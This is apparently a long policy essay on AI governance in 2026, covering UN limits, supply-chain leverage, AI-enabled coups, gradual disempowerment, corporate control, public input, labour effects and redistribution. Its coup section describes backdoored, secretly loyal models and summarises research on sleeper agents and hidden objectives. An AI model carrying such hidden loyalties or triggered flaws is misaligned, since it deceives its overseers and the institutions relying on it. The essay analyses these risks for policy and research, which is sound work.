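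The limits of UN action on AI became clear in one week of September 2026, described in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) for the Future of Life Institute. On Monday, a panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after the attack on Hugging Face. On Tuesday, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On Wednesday, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. The Council can pass binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto them.

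China says it wants the UN to have a central role in AI governance. In Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, a Foreign Ministry spokesman says this would make governance fairer. The position is popular with developing countries and commits China to little while the UN has no power to inspect Chinese developers. Whether China let foreign experts examine one of its data centres would be better evidence of its intentions.

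### States without frontier developers

Other countries bear many of the risks of AI but don't control the companies that build it. For example, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal, and Australia could not have inspected the agent beforehand. In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, wants more than declarations. In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, Palacio (2026) argues that a framework would be legitimate only if middle powers and developing countries had a voice, and that it must not look like an alliance against China.

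Several of these states control something that frontier developers need. Trager lists lithography machines (which print circuits on chips) from the Netherlands, optical equipment from Germany, memory from South Korea, and chipmaking materials from Japan and Taiwan. Countries with land and electricity for data centres have some influence too. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to the Vanguard USA article. If Malaysia enforces this, the disclosures will provide the kind of record that a verification system needs, without a treaty.

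Using this leverage against Washington or Beijing would also hurt the countries that hold it. The Netherlands could stop selling lithography machines, but the US government could respond by blocking the supply of a crucial light source that ASML, the Dutch manufacturer, gets from its subsidiary in California. Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence. Companies also lose sales when exports to China are restricted. On a visit to Beijing, the Dutch foreign minister opposed an American bill that would tighten curbs on chipmaking equipment for China and insisted that export controls are a Dutch decision, according to elbalad.news' *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. He and his Chinese counterpart also supported international governance of military AI and a UN role in it.

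Such countries are therefore more likely to use their position to win a seat in negotiations than to cut off a great power. They would be stronger together. If only the Netherlands made its exports depend on safety rules, Washington could punish it, but punishing all five suppliers that Trager names would be much harder because American developers need their products. But the five countries would first have to agree among themselves, and each would be tempted to let the others take the risk.

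## Who would hold power, and with what legitimacy?

The Netherlands has some influence over AI because other countries need its machines. Ordinary people have influence over their rulers for a similar reason. Governments need soldiers, officials and taxpayers, companies need staff, and any of these people can refuse to cooperate. Few ever do, but rulers who expect refusal have a reason to be careful.

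In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers moved slowly, and the head of the army's special forces later testified that he had not obeyed an order to drag lawmakers out. Lawmakers who got inside voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April and credited the outcome partly to protesters and to the reluctance of soldiers and police. If the troops had been machines that followed orders exactly, they might have cleared the building before the vote.

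### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, examines what could happen if AI can replace the people a coup plot needs. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 officers, and each has a 99.5 per cent chance of going along and keeping quiet. If they decide independently, the chance that all 1,000 do so is under 1 per cent. If the plot needs only ten people because AI does the rest, the chance is 95 per cent. Real officers don't decide independently, because they watch one another, and the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers mostly join the side they expect to win. Even so, a smaller plot has fewer people who might expose it.

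Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could give a few people this power. One is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. A president might replace officials with systems that follow the president's instructions, and a chief executive might do the same with research staff. Each replacement could look like an ordinary efficiency measure, but eventually there might be nobody left who would refuse an illegal order.

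Someone inside an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to them. The model would behave normally in tests, and ministries and armies would adopt it without knowing that it would act for that person at a chosen moment. If companies use models to build later models, this hidden loyalty could spread to them too.

The last is exclusive access. If one developer's AI began to improve itself, the people who controlled it might have the equivalent of an enormous staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers that nobody else could match. They might use it to take over the armed forces or build forces of their own. A head of state with the same advantage could remove the checks on their own power.

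Hidden loyalties have the best experimental support. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed.

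These experiments suggest that auditors need more access than an ordinary customer has. But a model that reacts to a date is much simpler than one that works out how to serve its master's interests and waits for the right moment to act, and nobody has shown that a developer can build the second kind. The arguments for the other two mechanisms depend more on forecasts. A loyal AI workforce matters only if AI can run a ministry or an army. Exclusive access requires a long lead, and rivals currently catch up within months.

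Davidson and colleagues want developers to adopt rules that require their AI systems, including those used only inside the company, to refuse to help anyone seize power. They also recommend audits for hidden loyalties, security that stops insiders from altering a model unnoticed, and giving several bodies that can check one another access to the best systems. Armed forces should use AI that obeys the law instead of one person, and should buy it from more than one supplier.

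A rule that AI systems must refuse illegal orders is hard to apply in the cases that matter most, such as a disputed election in which both sides say they have the law behind them. A system that refused every doubtful order would be useless in a real emergency, and one that chose a side would be making a constitutional judgement. An AI that disobeys its owners on principle is also harder to correct if its principles are wrong. Human soldiers pose the same problem, but they don't all make the same mistake at once, as copies of one AI system could.

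### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone taking it from them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways people keep institutions working in their interests. People do this explicitly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and implicitly because economies and states can't function without human work. They think the implicit way may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never had to live without it.

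They trace how AI could weaken this dependence in three parts of the state:

- **Taxes.** A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has reason to educate them and listen to them. If most revenue came from AI companies' profits, it would have less reason to do either.
- **Security forces.** A government can't badly mistreat the groups from which it recruits its police and soldiers. Automated forces and surveillance would remove that limit, and might let officials stop a protest before it began.
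- **Law.** Judges and officials use discretion when they apply rules. If AI drafted and interpreted the law, it might become too complex for citizens to use without AI.

People could lose power this way without a misbehaving AI or a plot. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure from rivals. Solving the problem in one place can also make it worse in another. For example, state support for people whose jobs have gone can leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues think growth might stay high and life might even improve for a while, which would make the loss of power harder to notice. In the worst case, people could no longer afford land, energy and food because machines used these more profitably.

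The closest real example of a government that needs little from its people is the rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. Scholars disagree about how far oil money harms democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that it did not generally promote dictatorship. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that the harm appears after the 1970s, when governments took over the oil companies' profits. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a loss of dependence on taxpayers. But Norway still needs its people as workers, soldiers and officials. No country has ever done without all three at once, so the claim that AI could weaken democracy by making governments less dependent on their people is an extrapolation.

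Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the problem, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how complex legislation has become. They also suggest mandatory human oversight, limits on AI systems owning property, and AI delegates that could argue for a person's interests at machine speed. They regard most limits on AI as stopgaps, because countries that accepted them would fall behind those that did not. They admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for preventing the outcome.

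### What already limits such power

A sceptic can reply that free countries already have defences against concentrated power. Constitutions split authority among legislatures, courts and elected leaders, and armies don't give software control of their weapons just because a company asks. Companies also limit one another, since customers who distrust one developer can buy from another. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would give people time to notice mistakes.

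This reply is strong for the near future, and it shows why the worst scenarios need several things to go wrong together. But South Korea's constitution worked partly because soldiers were slow to carry out their orders, so the case supports the sceptic only as long as armies consist of people. Constitutions also restrain governments far more than companies. Competition is a check while rivals are close, but it would weaken if self-improving AI turned a short lead into a long one.

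In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička makes a different objection, that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. People in these scenarios lose jobs, influence and rights without organising, striking or voting for someone who promises to stop the losses. He compares expectations about AI to a bank run, in which customers ruin a sound bank because they believe it will fail. Fear of advanced AI could similarly cause upheaval before such AI exists, an outcome he calls a "social singularity".

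Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture against it. Neither side shows whether resistance would succeed. Timing favours Jedlička's argument, because many people would notice lost jobs and influence while employers and governments still needed many others. But resistance doesn't always protect freedom, and a frightened public might support a leader who promised to seize the AI companies and rule by decree.

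### Who controls the companies now

The chief executives of frontier developers answer to very different people.

| Company | Who can replace its leaders | Limit on that power |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation, which appoints the company's board | Most directors sat on both boards when this structure began in October 2025 |
| Anthropic | A board, most of whose members a trust can appoint; the trustees own no shares | A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers |
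| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who hold just over half the votes in its parent, Alphabet | Other shareholders can't outvote them if they agree |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60 per cent of the votes | Other shareholders can't outvote him |
| xAI | Elon Musk, who controls its parent, SpaceX | Few inside the company |

Formal control can fail when someone tries to use it. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within five days. The board had the legal right to decide, but the staff had more power and used it to defend him against his overseers. If AI did most of the research, a threat to leave would carry less weight, whichever side the staff took.

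The US government is also acquiring shares in private companies. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, counts 41 companies in which it has done so during Trump's second term, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Earlier governments mostly bought shares during wars and crises, with approval from Congress, which this one has not sought. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* puts the total at around $30 billion and reports that analysts consider the legal authority for many of the deals untested.

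The US government's largest stake in a chip company is 9.9 per cent of Intel, which cost $8.9 billion and came without a board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. In July 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) described a similar idea for OpenAI. A 5 per cent stake would be worth about $43 billion at the company's March valuation. Days later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had held no such talks. Trump has since told *TIME* magazine that he "might" take stakes in both companies but flatly rejected nationalising the leading laboratories, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*.

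The size of a government's stake in a company is a poor guide to the influence it brings. In 2021 a Chinese state fund bought 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary and got one of its three board seats. The US government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters. The government has no such rights at Intel, but Trump had called for the chief executive to resign only days before the government and the company agreed on the stake. CBS News reports that the White House was instrumental in restoring Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive, and that Trump has considered a stake in Nvidia too.

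Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares a government that owns shares in the companies it regulates to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. If the government had owned 5 per cent of OpenAI in June 2026, for example, its licence order against Anthropic would have hurt a competitor of a company it partly owned. Officials might have made the same decision on the evidence, but outsiders could not have been confident of that.

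### A few firms, one state project or many holders

A few private firms now control the most capable AI systems. They can check the state, as Anthropic did when it refused the military some uses of its models. But a firm can suffer for doing so, as Anthropic did when the government blacklisted it. Such a firm is also an odd check on government, because voters chose neither Anthropic's managers nor its terms of use. People who welcomed the refusal might feel differently if a company withheld its models from a government they supported.

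A single state project would end the race between domestic companies and could be easier to guard against spies. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to develop AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. A legislature could in principle oversee such a project, as it oversees the armed forces. But the project would give the executive, which already commands the army and the police, control of the most capable AI, and secrecy would make it hard for legislators to see how leaders used it. It would also remove the private firms that might refuse the government's demands.

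The opposite approach is to spread control widely. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn of a "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligence. They want data centres and the chip supply chain distributed across democratic countries, and many parties to have access to frontier AI. When more parties hold control, it is harder for any one of them to dominate, but more likely that one is careless or malicious.

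Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of someone using AI to seize power is 20 per cent with one holder, 5 per cent with five and 1 per cent with fifty, and that each holder has the same small, independent chance of causing a catastrophe through misuse or accident. Adding holders then lowers the risk of a seizure of power but raises the risk of a catastrophe.

| Holders | Chance of a seizure of power | Total risk if each holder has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe | Total risk if each has a 0.01% chance |
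|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 21% | 20% |
| 5 | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| 50 | 1% | 40% | 1.5% |

The safest number of organisations to hold an AI system depends on what the system can do. A handful is safest if a single bad holder could easily cause a catastrophe, while wide access is much safer if one holder can do little harm alone. Fifty organisations might safely hold a model that is very good at accounting, but not one that can design a pathogen.

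Access to a model is also different from control over it. Millions of people can use a model through a website while one company keeps the weights. This arrangement protects against some misuse but leaves users dependent on the company's permission, as Anthropic's customers found during the June suspension. Open weights are much harder to take back, which makes them both a protection against concentrated power and a danger.

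Spreading control would not solve the slower problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and might make it worse, because more competitors would mean more pressure on each to hand decisions to machines. A few developers under strong outside supervision, with wide access to less dangerous systems, looks like the most defensible arrangement at present. That arrangement would fail if the supervisors and the companies came to share an interest, and government shareholdings in the companies make that more likely.

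### Who may impose risk on everyone?

If a developer believes that its system has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, releasing it means accepting about 80 million expected deaths. Companies impose smaller risks on strangers all the time through cars, chemicals and power stations. Usually a government has licensed the activity, the people at risk can vote that government out, and victims can sue, but none of these safeguards would work for human extinction.

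Knowing more about the risk than anyone else would not by itself give developers the right to decide for others, though they might offer it as a justification. The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. A surgeon, for example, knows more than a patient but still needs the patient's permission to operate.

Getting everyone's permission is impossible, and requiring it would let any one of eight billion people block a technology that the rest wanted. Refusing can also harm people, since someone may die of a disease that advanced AI would have cured. Workable consent has to come through institutions that represent the people affected, and by Dafoe's test of institutional fit, no such institution covers the whole world.

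In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn avoid having to settle which theory of politics is right. They ask in which direction the special features of superintelligence should push policy, whatever a person's starting values, and they call this a vector field approach. Several of their policy desiderata concern efficiency, such as seizing the opportunity, keeping AI safe and avoiding conflict. Others concern digital minds, and the quality of decision-making, which should be wise, quick and adaptable. Their desiderata on allocation bear most directly on legitimacy:

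- **Universal benefit.** Everyone exposed to the risk should get a share of the gains, as compensation.
- **Magnanimity.** Where a tiny fraction of the new wealth could satisfy some group's values, and nobody objects except on grounds of cost, society should satisfy them.
- **Continuity.** The transition should respect existing expectations and should not concentrate power far beyond what people accept today.

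Sharing the benefits of AI with everyone makes it fairer to impose the risk on them, but it does not amount to consent. Someone who would have refused the gamble gets a share anyway, and if the gamble ends in extinction, nobody gets anything. Continuity is a more useful test because observers can apply it before the outcome is known. For example, they can ask whether a developer's plans would leave courts, elections and rival companies with roughly the influence they have now. But the desire for quick decisions by experts conflicts with giving the public a say.

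### Could people legitimately be ruled by AI?

The harder question is whether the AI itself could hold authority. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, imagines a superintelligent system with a limited public role, such as checking whether states comply with a treaty. Human institutions could override it and would have to renew its mandate regularly. Rost assumes the system at least tries to do its job, then tests the arrangement on six dimensions.

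| Dimension | What it asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Could citizens follow and assess its reasons? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Non-domination | Could people effectively contest its decisions? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Would it take on only what lower levels of government can't do? | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Could society cope if it broke down? | Fails, but better institutions might help |
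| Accountability | Could someone make it explain itself, and penalise it? | Unresolved, and depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Could people correct it or shut it down? | Unresolved, and depends on technical progress |

The legitimacy result depends on the difference between reasons that someone hides and reasons that nobody could understand. American courts have used COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, and its maker kept the method a trade secret. A law could end this opacity by forcing disclosure, but a superintelligent system's reasons might remain beyond human understanding even after full disclosure.

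Subsidiarity fails because the system's continued success would expand its role. Legislatures would sensibly give it more tasks. In a crisis it would exceed its mandate, and people would approve afterwards. Problems related to its assigned tasks would make the limits of its role unclear. Each step might be democratic, but together they would leave little for elected bodies to decide.

Rost also argues that existing checks work because they can fail separately. A central bank that explains its reasoning badly must still testify to legislators, who can replace its governors. If three independent checks each had a 20 per cent chance of failing, all three would fail less than 1 per cent of the time. If an AI system were far more capable than its overseers, all three checks would depend on the same ability to judge its work, and the chance of all three failing together could approach 20 per cent.

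One option is to judge an authority by its results. People can tell whether prices are stable without understanding monetary policy, and might trust an AI on the same basis. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy, but points out that a much more capable system could influence the measures people used to judge it.

A critic could say Rost guaranteed the failure by judging a superhuman system with theories that require rulers people can understand. Rost replies that the same test gives mixed results for existing institutions, so it is not rigged. This only partly answers the objection, because Rost also defines a "radical" gap in ability as one so large that overseers can no longer judge the system independently, and some of the failures follow almost directly from that definition. The paper is most useful for showing which abilities overseers must not lose. Overseers could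 start to lose these abilities well before superintelligence if ministers came to rely on AI advice that neither they nor their officials could check.

### Asking the public

A few developers have tried asking the public directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population, what rules a chatbot should follow (*Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a written "constitution", then trained one small model on it and another on Anthropic's own constitution.

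About half of the public's version overlapped with the company's, but the public's version put more emphasis on balanced information and access for people with disabilities. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. Rost sees such work as a possible way for people to keep some control over systems they can't fully understand.

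The trial shows that public input can shape a model without making it worse. But the participants were all Americans, and they gave their views only on a chatbot's manners and values, not on whether a company should build more dangerous systems or how much risk was acceptable. They mostly voted alone instead of hearing evidence and arguing, and Anthropic remained free to ignore the result.

Ireland used a more demanding design in 2016 and 2017, when its Citizens' Assembly brought together 99 randomly chosen people, chaired by a judge. They spent five weekends on the country's abortion ban, hearing experts and campaigners before they voted. The assembly recommended change, a parliamentary committee studied the proposal, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters approved it in a referendum. The assembly had influence because the government had promised to respond to it and the public had the final vote.

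An assembly on AI could decide what evidence a developer must show before training a system that can improve itself, and a legislature could commit in advance to vote on that decision. The decision would then have far more legitimacy than one made by a company's board. But the assembly would represent only one country, so people elsewhere would need their own assemblies, and governments willing to raise the results with Washington and Beijing.

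## Who would gain, who would lose, and can the gains be shared?

Economic growth doesn't guarantee the universal benefit that Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn want. The industrial revolution eventually made almost everyone in Britain richer, but for about two generations most of the gains may have gone to the owners of factories and machines.

### Engels' pause

In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) estimates that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (pay adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 per cent. He named this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Few people who started work in 1790 lived to see wages catch up.

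Allen thinks the new technology itself caused the delay in wage growth. Machines raised the demand for capital, which was scarce, so the rate of profit rose from about 10 per cent to more than 20. Owners saved part of their profits and built more machines. By the middle of the century Britain had enough capital for the new methods, and wages then rose in line with output because the additional machines still needed workers.

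Other historians dispute the numbers. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, corrects Allen's 46 per cent to 39 and lists several rival estimates of wages. Most wage series are based on daily pay, although nobody knows how many days a year labourers worked. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages?*, avoid this problem by using the pay of workers hired by the year. Gregory Clark's series shows the fastest wage growth.

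| What grew between 1780 and 1840 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, Crafts | 39% |
| Real wages, the index Allen cites | 12% |
| Real wages, the same pay data with Allen's own price index | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |

Clark's figures show no pause at all. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the two highest estimates, and still finds that wages lagged behind output. But he also finds that labour's share of national income hardly changed, at 61 per cent in 1770 and 59 per cent in 1840. Both can be true because exports such as cotton cloth were getting much cheaper, so the prices of what workers made fell relative to the prices of what they bought. The share of income going to profits did grow, but mostly because the share going to landowners shrank. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation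 and the labour market*, still describes average real wages as flat from 1770 to 1840. Pay probably lagged behind output for decades, but historians haven't settled by how much.

Averages don't show what happened to particular trades. Handloom weavers earned 75 pence a week in 1770. Spinning machines then made yarn cheap and plentiful, and because only people could weave it, weavers' pay rose to 276 pence by 1805. Power looms could also do the weaving, and by 1830 handloom weavers' pay had fallen back to 75 pence. Their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850.

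### What decides whether pay rises

Spinning machines complemented the weavers, and power looms replaced them. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, build their analysis of AI on this distinction. In one version of their model, the total cognitive work done in an economy is

S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)

where H is human work, AI is work done by machines, β is the weight on human work, and ω measures how easily one can stand in for the other. A negative ω means that each needs the other. If ω is positive, AI can do the work alone.

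If β is 0.5, human work stays at 1 and AI's work grows from 1 to 9 (all invented figures), the formula gives very different results for people.

| | AI helps workers (ω = −1) | AI can replace workers (ω = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Total cognitive work | Rises from 1 to 1.8 | Rises from 1 to 5 |
| Pay for a unit of human work | Rises from 0.5 to 1.62 | Stays at 0.5 |
| Human share of the income | Rises from 50% to 90% | Falls from 50% to 10% |

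AI that replaces people greatly increases output, but none of the increase reaches workers. Their pay could even fall, since the units of cognitive work used to measure it in the table lose value as AI makes them plentiful.

Growiec and colleagues find that partial automation need not hurt workers permanently. If AI takes over many tasks but people remain essential for some, workers move to those tasks and earn more because their labour is the scarce input. Inequality may rise for a long time before that happens. Once AI can do every essential task, labour's share of income falls towards zero. So does the share earned by AI software, since developers can copy it onto any available computer. The income goes to whoever owns the chips, robots and other physical capital.

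Full replacement of workers would remove the political leverage they have because others need them, and it would also weaken governments' finances. Rich countries raise about half of their tax revenue from personal income tax and social contributions, which fall mainly on pay. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to owners, and the government taxes wages at 30 per cent and capital income at 15 per cent. It collects 24. If output grows to 130 but workers' share falls to 10 per cent, the government collects about 21, while far more people need its help.

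### What the job figures of 2026 show

The most detailed evidence comes from the American payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do, then compare employment in each group since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

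Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations more exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the rest. Their employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Older workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly cut back on hiring young people rather than dismissing them, and the declines are concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them.

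Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these facts without claiming that AI caused them. The gap shrinks when they account for the education that jobs require, some of the difference began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain from 2022. That timing casts doubt on AI as the cause, because few firms used generative AI then and interest rates were rising. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so rates can't explain all of it.

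The same study finds no general loss of jobs. Total employment in its sample rose by about 6 per cent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4 per cent. Other research has found similar results. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1 per cent (*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, 2025). But their data ended in 2024, before companies widely used AI agents.

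We can't learn much about transformative AI from either kind of result. A careful study of weavers in 1805 would have correctly found that spinning machines had almost quadrupled their pay, but it would have been useless for predicting the effect of the power loom. Today's figures mostly describe AI that still needs people, in an economy where most firms don't yet use it. The fall in young people's hiring might be an early sign that AI is replacing workers, or it might be a temporary adjustment.

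Economists therefore use models to project the next few years. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model AI taking over cognitive tasks while displaced workers look for jobs in other occupations. Most of the results below come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

| Scenario for 2030 | Share of tasks that use AI | GDP compared with no AI | Unemployment |
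|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% higher | About 0.1 points higher |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% higher | 4.6% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | 32% higher | Nearly 12% |

In the extreme scenario of a model published by Anthropic's research institute, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45.2 per cent and capital income is 81.4 per cent higher than without AI, according to the website The State of AI. Workers as a group would earn about the same as without AI, and owners of capital would get almost the whole gain. The model gives no probabilities for its scenarios, and Anthropic has an interest in seeming both powerful and responsible. But concern about the outcome goes well beyond AI companies. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) describes a July letter in which more than 200 people, including the economists Joseph Stiglitz,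 Paul Krugman and Daron Acemoglu, urged governments to study the effects and prepare guardrails.

### Taxes and shared ownership

If income moves to the owners of machines, governments can tax those owners or make more people owners. Growiec and colleagues compare the main proposals, assuming that people keep control of AI. Most include universal basic income, an equal and unconditional payment to everyone. On the researchers' measure, the payment alone doesn't reduce inequality, so whether inequality falls depends on who pays for it.

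| Proposal | Income inequality after full automation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital: everyone gets a share of the income from capital | Lower | It stops working if people can sell their shares |
| Tax on capital or compute, paid out equally | Lower | Owners can move capital abroad or hide it |
| Permits to build compute and robots, with the revenue paid out equally | Lower | Countries have to agree on a limit |
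| Tax on land or energy, paid out equally | Somewhat lower | Natural resources earn less than 5% of income today |
| Tax on consumption, paid out equally | Somewhat lower | It misses whatever AI reinvests |
| Tax on the use of AI models, paid out equally | Unchanged | Software's share of income shrinks |

A tax on the use of AI models could help in the short run, while AI companies earn a large share of the income. The prediction that it would fail in the long run assumes that software becomes cheap. Growiec and colleagues leave monopoly power out of their model. If one company had the only system capable of some vital task, it could keep charging a high price, and a tax on that income would raise a lot of money.

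The permit scheme comes from *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), by the AI Futures Project. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* reports that Seb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts permits alone could pay for a larger welfare state.

Public ownership would raise little today. The 5 per cent stake in OpenAI reported in July would be worth about $126 for each American in total, not per year. The stake would become valuable only if OpenAI did, which makes it a kind of insurance. It would grow if AI replaced people at work, when they would need the money, and they would lose little by holding it if AI remained a useful tool.

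### The Windfall Clause

Governments may not act in time, and their taxes mostly benefit their own citizens. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, a GovAI report, therefore propose that AI companies sign a binding promise, before they are rich, to give away part of any extremely large profits. The payment depends on a company's annual profit before tax as a share of world output. Their illustrative rates work like tax brackets:

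- nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output;
- 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output;
- 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent;
- 50 per cent of anything above that.

If world output is $100 trillion and a company makes a profit of $2 trillion, it pays nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion and $200 billion on the last $1 trillion. The total is $209 billion, or about 10 per cent of the profit.

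When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything. Some technology companies, including Apple and Alphabet, now do too. World output was roughly $117 trillion in Apple's 2025 financial year, which put the threshold at about $117 billion. Apple made about $133 billion before tax that year, so it would have owed about $160 million. OpenAI, which built ChatGPT, would owe nothing, since even its annual revenue is well below the threshold.

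An early promise to share a windfall costs little because the windfall is unlikely. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter version of the proposal, considers a company with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. The expected cost of signing, in today's terms, is about $649 million, around 60 per cent more than the most generous corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. American courts judge a company's gifts by what its directors knew at the time, so O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that directors could lawfully sign.

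A windfall clause might also make a race safer. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, find that companies in their model often benefit from joining, and benefit more often when competition is more dangerous. Sharing the winner's gains could reduce the danger by making losing less bad, which would lower enmity between rivals. In the 2013 race model, with a lead of 0.2, a fall in enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 would cut the risk of disaster from 60 to 20 per cent. But a promise to give 10 per cent of profits to humanity in general would probably reduce a rival's enmity by much less.

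The clause also has gaps. It applies only to profits, and a company that spends all its income on data centres can make its shareholders very rich without reporting any. It also applies to each company separately, so fifty companies that each earned 0.09 per cent of world output would owe nothing, even though together they would earn 4.5 per cent.

### Promises and losers

A government could instead compensate the people who lose from AI, but it would have to find them. In 1962 the US Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance for workers who lost their jobs to imports, though the programme has accepted no new applicants since July 2022 because Congress let its authority lapse. Applicants had to show that trade was to blame, and it would often be harder to show that AI was. If the Stanford findings reflect AI, its first losers are young people who were never hired, so they have no dismissal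 to document. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes work by Manning and Aguirre on which groups and places are most exposed and which could adapt best. Governments can use such research to guide spending on training, but not to identify who would have got a particular job.

Paying everyone avoids this problem but costs much more. A payment of $1,000 a month to 260 million American adults would total about $3.1 trillion a year, roughly 60 per cent of federal revenue in 2025.

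Uncertainty about who will gain or lose can also make it easier to agree to share the gains. People who don't know whether AI will replace them have a reason to support insurance now, and a company that doubts it will ever earn a windfall has little reason to refuse the clause. These incentives disappear once the winners are known. An early promise must still hold when breaking it becomes profitable, which is Fearon's commitment problem again.

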